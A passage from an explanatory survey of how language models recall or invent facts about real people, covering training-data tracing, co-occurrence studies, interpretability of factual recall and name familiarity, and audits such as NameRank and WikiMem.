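1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, without running past the end of a sentence.
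2. It keeps the stretches least likely to recur by chance, judging by their length and how common their words are.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they fit the question and answer as a whole.

When OLMo generated "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in the training text and displayed the documents containing them. Users can usually open the original web page to judge whether it is reliable.

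### What a match can prove

A match shows that the model could have learned the words from its training text, but not that it did, or that the statement is true. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. Many of these documents are only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale of 0 to 3.

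Matches with training text also can't easily distinguish stored facts from recombined fragments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows the method applied to a biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching stretch ends with "Born on March 30, 1968, in", and the next begins with "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada". The claim that she was born in Charlemagne spans the two stretches, so neither contains it. The biography looks stitched together from fragments, but a model that had stored her birthplace would probably use the same stock phrases.

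The index can also serve as a language model that only recombines text from the corpus. It finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and predicts whatever came next there. In *Infini-gram*'s tests, this method correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in new text written by people. It was good at completing phrases such as "born in" and names already begun, but Liu and colleagues judged it poor at recalling facts, such as how the right name starts. They give examples but no separate score for facts. Still, the result suggests that copying the usual continuation isn't enough to answer many relational questions.

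### What a missing match can prove

Failing to find an exact match is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the training text, because the text may state it in other words. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that 41% of the key phrases in one set of trivia questions and 55% in another never occur in the training corpus. One of these phrases is "ubuntu project founder", although many web pages presumably name Ubuntu's founder. Paraphrases would also inflate the share of facts that appear only once, which Kalai and colleagues use in their bound, because a fact stated twice in different words would be counted as two facts that each appear once.

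Changing only the names in a text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method at finding the source. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. The same could happen when a model turns "Ann's mother" into "her mother".

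The source of an answer may be in another language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo could recall some facts in languages such as Catalan even though its training text rarely stated them in those languages. In most of these cases, the fact was common in the English text.

Searching the training text for two names together is more informative than searching for a sentence, because names vary less than wording does. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-2 who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* was. Without a search, OLMo-2 named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and said his mother was Natalia Maslennikova. When given a search result that identified the director as Xawery Żuławski, it said his mother was Anna Żuławski. The corpus never mentions Xawery Żuławski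 and Anna Żuławski together, and his actual mother is Małgorzata Braunek. Both answers gave the mother her son's surname, which suggests that OLMo-2 guessed from his name.

Even this test can mislead, because the corpus may refer to a person by a nickname or maiden name, and a model can sometimes infer a link that no document states.

### Three different counts

Suppose Nora Vale and Tom Reiss present the same television news programme, and Nora's husband is Paul Orme, a dentist. A search of an invented corpus gives these counts:

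| Number of documents that | Nora and Tom | Nora and Paul |
|---|---|---|
| name Nora | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| name both people | 9,000 | 15 |
| say the two are married | 0 | 12 |

The first count suggests that a model should know a lot about Nora. But if we ask whom she married, only the third count favours the right answer. Training on the 9,000 documents that name both presenters makes "Tom Reiss" more likely in text about Nora, whatever the question. A model that relied on this association would say she is married to Tom. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that models learning new facts from a small amount of text are biased towards learning which words occur together instead of how the things are related.

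The third count matters most, but it is the hardest to obtain because a document can state a marriage in many ways. Most studies therefore use one of the first two counts instead.

### How accuracy depends on exposure

#### The studies of 2022

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people write about it. They asked ten models 14,000 questions about 16 relations. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the best GPT-3 model scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Popularity made little difference on questions about which country something belongs to, and the researchers suspected that the models were guessing many of these answers from names.

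Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They used software that recognises a person or place under different names. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy, so frequent mentions of the subject did not help much unless the answer appeared with it.

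People, unlike the models, did best on questions with few matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without the documents they had matched to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

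The experiment is good evidence that models learn these answers from documents that mention both names. It can't show whether a model needs a statement of the relation, because it removed documents that state the relation along with documents that only mention both names. Of the 300 matched documents the researchers read, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question.

#### What newer work adds

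Work on OLMo models supports the link between exposure and recall. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that named both subject and object. The chance of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93. For English, a threshold of 108 documents best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it did not, classifying 82% of them correctly. But OLMo answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked almost as well. The threshold therefore doesn't tell us how many documents a model needs to learn a fact about a person.

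How often a name appears in the training text may matter most when the name is rare. Min and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on questions that combine facts. It scored 11% to 13% when the names in the question appeared up to 50 times on average, and 23% to 30% when they appeared more often. Above 50 mentions, accuracy did not rise consistently, even for names with more than 5,000 mentions.

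Newer evidence gives more reason for optimism about larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, checked more than 8,900 scholarly references produced by 38 models. Model size and the frequency of the topic in training text together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. In their formula, greater size can make up for lower frequency, so a larger model should need fewer mentions. However, they measured how common a topic was, which may differ greatly from how often the text named a particular author.

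In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That now looks too high, because Gemini 3 Pro had encoded many of the rare facts in the WikiProfile test, though it often failed to recall them. The comparison is rough, because Google has published neither the model's size nor its training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent.

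### When the wrong answer is named more often

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for errors like the invented marriage of Nora and Tom. They asked GPT-J to complete statements and counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer:

| Statement | Right answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
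|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share reached 95% for facts whose right answer almost never appeared with the subject. That increase is partly arithmetic, because almost any wrong answer will have a higher count when the right answer's count is near zero. The counts also don't distinguish people with the same name, so some of the 246 documents may be about other men called Tim Mitchell.

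Choosing the answer named most often with the subject is still a fairly good strategy. When Kang and Choi limited the choices to the set of correct answers for each relation, this strategy was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. Their slides about the work illustrate the strategy's weakness with a hypothetical model that outputs that Barack Obama married Hillary Clinton. News reports often mention the two together, but Obama's wife is Michelle.

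*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* had already estimated, from 32 models, that such counts have a causal effect on the predictions of BERT-like models. Stronger models may depend on these counts less. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could match technical concepts to their identification codes. The wrong answers from Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to be concepts that are common on the web, but GPT-4's did not.

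Many errors in newer open models still come from names that appear together in the training text. Min and colleagues examined 385 false sentences from OLMo-2's wrong answers to two sets of questions. About half linked two names that never appeared within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus. In about a third, the names did appear together, but the model stated the wrong relation between them. Also searching for the exact claim, such as "Nora Vale married Tom Reiss", raised the share of false sentences detected from about 50% to about 80%, but it would also flag many true claims that are worded differently in the corpus.

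Models can also link people whom the text hardly ever names together. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, asked about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. In the training data of the three models they traced, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The false link came from the question, and the models elaborated on it. When the models named the wrong college for a US senator, however, the right one was often in the corpus. In those cases, missing or misleading text can't explain the error, so the models had either not stored the fact or failed to recall it.

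### Which tasks follow the corpus

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with other tasks. They paired related phrases from each question and its answer, and calculated how often documents containing the first phrase also contained the second. They then checked whether Pythia models gave answers higher probabilities when the paired phrases appeared together more often.

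The link was strongest for trivia questions, with a correlation above 0.35, and grew with model size. It was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics. These results fit the division between facts and rules that Farné and colleagues studied.

Wang and colleagues call this correlation memorisation, but it doesn't establish that the model has stored the relation. A model that answered with names that often appear together in the training text would produce it too. OLMo-7B also answered more trivia questions correctly when the wording of the instructions resembled its training text (36.4%) than when it did not (29.8%).

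### Reciting a detail or connecting it to a person

A model may memorise a personal detail without associating it with its owner. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) draw this distinction in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*. A model has memorised an email address if it can produce the address when prompted with the text that preceded it in training. It has associated the address with its owner if it can produce the address from a prompt that an outsider could write, usually one containing the owner's name.

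They tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 people from the emails of the company Enron, which are part of the Pile. They left out Enron's own addresses, because these follow an obvious pattern. The table shows results for the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters:

| What the model received | Correct addresses |
|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training text | 8.80% |
| The person's name in an imitation of an email header | 1.24% |
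| "The email address of [name] is" | 0.03% |
| The name and five other people's addresses at the same domain | 37.06% |

The last figure is weak evidence of a serious leak of personal data, because a simple rule that copied the pattern of the five examples scored 46.85%. The model could have reached its score with little information about the person. Some of the 8.80% may also be guesswork, because 243 of the 285 correct addresses followed a standard pattern. With the email header, the model recovered 1.24% of the addresses that were in the training text and only 0.19% of those that were not, which is better evidence that the training text mattered.

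The results resemble those for people who each had a single invented biography. A model could recite the details of these biographies but seldom connect them to a name. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) later found that models made strong associations on general knowledge but weaker ones on emails. Both findings come from models much weaker than today's.

### Models with unpublished training text

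None of these searches can show where a closed model's answer came from, because its developer does not publish the training text. Researchers sometimes use an open corpus as a substitute. Large collections overlap, and Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia facts by number of relevant documents gave much the same order in five of them, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Min and colleagues used counts from OLMo-2's corpus to decide when GPT-5-chat should look something up. With this method, GPT-5-chat answered 59.7% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 51.0% for the next best method.

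These results show that the substitute works on average, mostly for subjects with many documents. It is much less reliable for Ann, who may be named on a single page. If OLMo-2's corpus never mentions Ann and Beth together, a closed model that correctly names Beth as Ann's mother may have been trained on a page that does. If OLMo-2's corpus does contain such a page, the closed model's developer may have filtered it out of its own training data. Only the developer can check whether the page was included, and finding it would not show whether the model learned the fact from that page or guessed it.

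## How a model retrieves a person's attributes internally

When a search of the training text can't settle whether a model recalled an answer or guessed it, researchers can also look for evidence in the model's calculations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record every number it computes between the question and the answer. If the model retrieves the name of Ann's mother rather than guessing it, some part of that calculation should depend on Ann in particular, and researchers can try to find that part.

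### From a name to an answer

A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, which in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J, and each layer adds two things to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each vector separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector. If the prompt is "Joe Montana plays the sport of", information about Montana has to reach the final "of", and only attention can carry it there from his name.

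Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They describe three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the person to the vector at the last token of the name, the first point at which the model has read the whole name.
2. The words that express the relation, such as "plays the sport of", pass information to the end of the prompt.
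3. In the upper layers, attention at the end of the prompt uses that information to extract the matching attribute from the name's vector.

The researchers examined what a name's vector contained by converting it into words, as a model does with its final vector to make a prediction. GPT-J's vector for Joe Montana gave "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", among others. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

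Some of these words are only loosely related to the person. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 XL's vector gave "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The third step therefore has to pick out the right one. The vector for Nora Vale, the invented newsreader, might contain both her husband's name and her co-presenter's, and the answer would depend on how well attention separated the two.

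In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, the answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention layer's output at the end of the prompt. In those cases, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. The remaining third showed no such extraction, and the model may have reached those answers in another way.

### What switching a part off can prove

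Reading words out of a vector shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. A probe might detect a woman's nationality in the vector for her name even if the model never uses it to answer a question about her job. To test whether the model uses information, researchers change only one component and see whether the answer changes. When Geva and colleagues stopped the name's information from reaching the end of the prompt in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect came in earlier layers, which is the evidence that the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the attribute does.

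Such an intervention shows that the answer depended on the connection, but not that the fact is stored there, since the connection may only carry information stored elsewhere. Geva and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues, who could change a stored fact by editing weights outside the location such methods had identified.

The location of factual associations also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, but that the associations are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models.

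Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly. For GPT-2 XL, these appear to be the same queries that Saynova and colleagues examined, and they found that cues could explain many of the answers. The three steps may therefore partly describe how the model guesses from names.

### One calculation for many people

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what calculation leads from the person to the answer. They found that for some relations a simple formula comes close:

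*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the vector at the last token of the person's name, taken from an early or middle layer, and *o* is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* depend on the relation but are the same for every person. The researchers estimated them from eight examples by measuring how small changes in *s* affect *o*. β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects *W*'s tendency to understate differences between people. If the formula works for "plays the instrument", the same *W* and *b* lead from Miles Davis to "trumpet" and from Carol Jantsch to "tuba".

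The researchers tested these linear maps in two ways. First, they counted how often a map gave the same first token as the full model. Then they ran the formula backwards to work out how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the answer would be "guitar", put the changed vector into the model, and checked whether it now answered "guitar". The second test is an intervention, so success suggests that the model uses the information that the map reads. The table shows some results for GPT-J:

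| Relation | Map agrees with the model | Edit changes the answer as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 88% | 99% |
| Person's native language | 65% | 87% |
| Person's instrument | 59% | 76% |
| Person's mother | 14% | 39% |
| Person's father | 7% | 28% |

The low scores for parents don't mean that GPT-J had stored few parents' names, because Hernandez and colleagues tested each map only on facts that the model got right. They counted those facts separately, and the number varied greatly between models:

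| Model | Mothers named correctly, of 994 | Fathers named correctly, of 991 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 84 (8%) | 109 (11%) |
| GPT-J | 183 (18%) | 206 (21%) |
| LLaMA-13B | 614 (62%) | 676 (68%) |

GPT-J could name about 183 mothers, but a linear map reproduced only about one in seven of its answers. The model must have reached most of the others by a more complicated calculation. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

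The counts somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because an answer needed only the right first token. The 962 distinct mothers' names begin with just 380 different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so a model could get credit for naming another woman whose name also starts with "Mary". Still, guessing common first names would not bring LLaMA-13B anywhere near 62%.

#### Why parents are a hard case

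The contrast between capitals and fathers persists in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They also estimated which words the model was likely to produce about each subject after the neutral phrase "is known for", which mentions no relation. The higher the model's answer ranked in this estimate, the better the map for that relation tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

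When OLMo wrote freely about a person, it included some part of the mother's or father's name only 10% or 11% of the time. When it wrote about a city, it named the country 96% of the time. The rarity of parents' names doesn't fully explain the poor maps for parents, which agreed with the model 30 to 38 percentage points less often than the general trend predicted. The number of possible answers probably matters too, since almost everyone in the data has a different father, while a map for instruments has only six possible answers.

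Even a good map may not represent the relation it is named after. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked on relations they were not made for, sometimes with more than 70% accuracy. They seemed to extract broad properties, such as a country or a gender. A map for native language might therefore extract little more than the country a person is associated with, which the person's name often suggests.

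#### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

When a map works, it can reveal a fact that is missing from the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time for GPT-J to complete. It gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the right map to the model's vector for the subject, such as "England", the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. This is direct evidence that a model can contain a fact and still output something else. The maps for parents are too poor to be much use for this.

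### Neurons that respond to a relation

If models look up facts by person and relation, some parts of the network should handle a given relation regardless of the person. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each of 12 relations, they picked the 3,000 neurons (single units in an MLP) whose activity best distinguished questions about that relation from questions about other relations. The smaller model has about 836,000 neurons.

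The researchers then set those neurons to zero and tested the models on 50 subjects they had not used to choose the neurons. Accuracy fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The drop can't come from losing facts about particular people, because the two sets of questions had no people in common. With one exception, the models still answered some questions about the relation correctly, though they failed more questions as the researchers switched off more neurons.

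The mother and father relations shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and switching off the father neurons also made the models worse at naming mothers. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations use a concept of being someone's parent. Part of the overlap may instead arise because the questions about mothers and fathers concerned many of the same people. Neurons for one relation can also interfere with recall of another. In the smaller model, accuracy on mothers improved when the researchers switched off the neurons for any of several other relations.

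These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that models only stitch common phrases together. In the cases studied, part of the calculation depends on the person and part on the relation, and changing the person's vector can change the answer predictably. An answer retrieved this way can still be false. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo confuses obscure actors with better-known people who share only their surname, and Cheang and colleagues found that a false answer based on a strong association looks much like a correct one inside the model. The maps also run only from child to parent, and models seem to store the reverse separately.

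Most of this evidence also comes from small or old models and from people prominent enough to appear in public databases. For someone described on only one web page, the early layers may add little to the name's vector, and these experiments don't show what the later layers extract in that case.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B that indicates when the model has no facts about a subject to retrieve. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's vector into a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

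One direction inside the model was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James. Another was active almost only on unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". This held whatever the type of subject.

Ferrando and colleagues showed that changing these directions affects whether a model answers. When they added the "unknown" direction to the vector for a name, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, but lowered refusals only slightly across the questions. Adding the "unknown" direction also weakened the attention that extracts attributes from a name, the third step in Geva and colleagues' account. The changes were large, about twice the size of the original vector, and the effects were weaker in the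 other two models.

#### A refusal that is on by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how groups of internal features, each a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning, strengthen or weaken one another. One group promotes a reply saying the model can't answer, and appears to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress that reply.

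When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport. When the question was about Michael Jordan, those features were active without intervention, and the model answered "Basketball".

The same mechanism can produce a false statement. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer about him too.

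Karpathy's name is familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal, but the model can't retrieve a paper by him. It has already begun to answer, so it gives the most plausible title for someone in his field. The same could happen with Ann if she writes a newspaper column. Thousands of articles might make her name familiar without naming her mother, and a model asked for her mother's name could then give a likely first name and Ann's surname.

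This account is incomplete and is based on a few detailed examples. The researchers often had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get an effect, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Familiarity without the facts

A larger test shows that a model's familiarity with a name can reveal little about the accuracy of its answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify 126 athletes, of whom a third were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented. Before a model began its answer, a probe could distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Brzezinka's other measures separated famous names from obscure real ones nearly as well, so the signal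 reflects how well known a person is rather than whether they exist.

The answers were far less reliable:

| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes with five fully correct answers out of five, of 42 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 |
| 7 billion | 10 |
| 11 billion | 19 |

The smaller models usually identified the athlete but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The grading was harsh because it could also fail answers that the length limit had cut off. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

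The models also barely used the signal. In 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. Developers could train a model to decline whenever a name is unfamiliar, but *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a rule would withhold answers about rarely mentioned people more often, presumably including some the model would have got right.

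A model's internal signals of whether an answer is right are weaker than its signals of whether a name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in an earlier Gemma model that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it ranked a right and a wrong answer correctly only 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Brzezinka also found it much harder to separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes than to separate famous athletes from invented ones.

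False familiarity still occurs in current models. The models that Wang and Song tested claimed to recognise some invented people and sometimes mistook one name for another. When a name differed from a public figure's by one letter, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took it for that figure 66% of the time. This helps if the user mistyped the name, but not if the name belongs to someone else.

#### The relation matters too

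Whether a model invents an answer also depends on which relation the question is about. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. The better a linear map fitted a relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. A map that works for every subject will also produce an answer for an invented one.

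The study doesn't prove that the maps cause the invented answers. Relations with good maps often have few possible answers, such as countries or constellations, which makes guessing easier. The researchers could not fully separate the two explanations.

Parent relations have poor maps, so this evidence suggests that models will decline questions about them more readily. But when models answered incorrectly about real subjects, they more often gave names that belong to nobody if the relation had a poor map. For example, one model said the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin was Salomon Menuhin. Lu and colleagues found no publicly known person of that name, but a reader would have little reason to doubt the answer because the surname is right.

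## Audits of what models say about real individuals

Outside auditors can't inspect the internal activity of most commercial models, so they can only ask about real people and compare the answers with the truth. Two audits from 2026 did this on a large scale. In one, researchers asked 36 models an open question about thousands of people and things. In the other, researchers tested eight models on 50 personal attributes, including the names of parents and spouses, and then asked ordinary people to check what GPT-4o produced about them.

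### Credit for one correct fact

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, introduced NameRank, a score for how many models recognise a name. A model counts as recognising a person if it states a specific true fact about them, which is closer to recall than to picking an answer from a list. The researchers asked each model about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects, using the prompt "Tell me what you know about [name], who [context]" and an instruction to answer "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. For a person, the context gives a role, an affiliation and a field, such as a professor of mathematics at MIT who works on a certain kind of equation.

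Gemini 3 Flash then judged each answer with the help of a short reference profile. An answer earns 1 if it contains at least one specific fact that is true of that exact person and that a model could not guess or take from the question. Otherwise it earns 0. The score is the average over the models:

NameRank = (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>36</sub>) / 36

where each *r* is one model's 1 or 0. Bojie Li, one of the two researchers, has a score of 0.22, which means that 8 of the 36 models stated such a fact about him.

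| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Researchers who originated a named method | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
| Authors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card (OpenAI's safety report on the model) | 0.09 |
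| Invented people and tools | At most 0.02 |

One correct fact earns full credit, so the score doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole answer. A model that names one of Ann's papers but gets her husband and birthplace wrong still scores 1. The 36 models range from the strongest available to one with 4 billion parameters, so the best models probably recognise more than 40% of working researchers.

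The near-zero score for invented people suggests that models seldom earn credit by guessing, but this test can't detect errors that the judge shares with a model. The judge can also credit a fact about a real person from its own knowledge, so a false claim about a researcher may earn credit if the judge's knowledge contains the same error. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is also one of the 36 models.

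The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. Li and Shi had two other models re-judge a sample of 538 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave much the same results as Gemini, but under GPT-5.1 the score fell from 0.42 to 0.18 for working researchers, from 0.12 to 0.03 for the mathematics medallists, and only from 0.95 to 0.77 for named methods. The order of the groups stayed the same, so it is safe to say that models recognise methods more often than researchers, and researchers more often than medallists. The share of models that has stored anything about a typical researcher is much less certain.

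### The work and the people behind it

Li and Shi argue that models learn about named things and only secondarily about the people who made them. They compared ten creators with something each had created or led, and in seven pairs the creation had the higher score. They also counted how often an answer about one member of the pair named the other:

| Creator and creation | Creator's score | Creation's score | Answers about the creator that name the creation | Answers about the creation that name the creator |
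|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiayi Weng, Tianshou | 0.22 | 0.78 | 25% | 0% |
| Aman Sanger, Cursor | 0.58 | 0.81 | 100% | 0% |
| Harrison Chase, LangChain | 0.75 | 0.94 | 100% | 22% |
| Tri Dao, FlashAttention | 0.72 | 0.94 | 74% | 54% |
| Simon Willison, Datasette | 0.83 | 1.00 | 54% | 89% |
| Andrej Karpathy, nanoGPT | 0.86 | 0.78 | 5% | 76% |

The first three rows are weak evidence of the reversal curse, because a 150-word description of a software tool can reasonably leave out who made it, even if the model could name the person when asked. Karpathy's row shows that what a description includes also depends on what else there is to say. Models surely link him to nanoGPT, since most of their answers about nanoGPT name him, but their answers about him nearly always mention other things instead. The 100% for Sanger may also be misleading, because the question gives the person's affiliation and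 so may have mentioned Cursor. A proper test would ask "Who founded Cursor?" and "What did Aman Sanger found?".

Two people with the same relation to a famous company can have very different scores. Perplexity, an AI search company, scores 0.89. Its co-founder Aravind Srinivas scores 0.75, but another co-founder, Johnny Ho, scores only 0.28.

Li and Shi also added the name of the creation to the question about the creator. Averaged over 11 pairs, this changed the creator's score by −0.01. The models got no credit for the hint itself, and it evidently didn't help them recall anything else. This suggests that models that failed to recognise these creators had mostly stored little about them, rather than just being unsure whom the question meant.

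#### What an author list teaches

The question described all 80 GPT-5 system card authors in the same words, presumably as authors of that report. If so, a model could get no credit for knowing that a person was an author, because the question had already stated it. The low score of 0.09 for this group shows that the models had stored little else about these people. The audit didn't test whether the models had stored the authorship or could name two co-authors.

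The same problem affects a comparison of older and newer models. Only models whose training text was collected after a report came out could have been trained on its author list. The DeepSeek-V3 authors scored an average of 0.01 with the earlier models and 0.12 with the later ones, while the GPT-5 authors scored 0.05 and 0.04. Across the same two splits, the scores of well-established groups rose by 0.35 and 0.16, because newer models recognise almost everyone better. Li and Shi conclude that appearing in the training text is far from enough for recognition. That is probably true, but an author list teaches a model little about a person beyond their authorship, which is the one fact the scoring gave no credit for.

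#### A complete list of medallists

Most tests of real people use people with a Wikipedia article. Li and Shi instead asked models about all 103 medallists of China's 2009 national informatics olympiad, regardless of what they did afterwards. Forty-six of them were not recognised by any model. The average score was 0.10 for gold medallists, 0.03 for silver and 0.02 for bronze. The highest score, 0.39, was for Wu Jiajun, who is now a professor of computer vision at Stanford.

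At least one model stated a specific true fact about each of the other 57 people, which is more than we might expect, since most of them are not public figures. For many of them, however, only one or two of 36 answers contained such a fact, and a stricter judge might have rejected those.

Professional standing only partly predicts recognition. Among 603 working researchers, citation counts explained about a fifth of the variation in scores. Academics at American universities averaged 0.64 and those at Chinese universities 0.33, though the Chinese sample had only eight people. The language of the question didn't cause the low scores for Chinese names, since no group's score moved by more than 0.04 when Li and Shi asked about 240 subjects in Chinese.

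### Ranking the true answer against false ones

NameRank credits any suitable fact, so it can't show whether a model has stored a particular relation. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, which tests one attribute at a time. It covers 243 attributes from Wikidata, each in several wordings. For each person, it puts the true value and 100 false ones in turn into the same sentence, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", and checks whether the model assigns the true version the highest probability.

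Some values are likely for anyone, and others are likely for anyone with a certain kind of name. Staufer corrects for both. Let *L*(Ann, *v*) be the negative log-likelihood of the sentence that gives Ann the value *v*, which is lower when the model finds the sentence more likely. The score is

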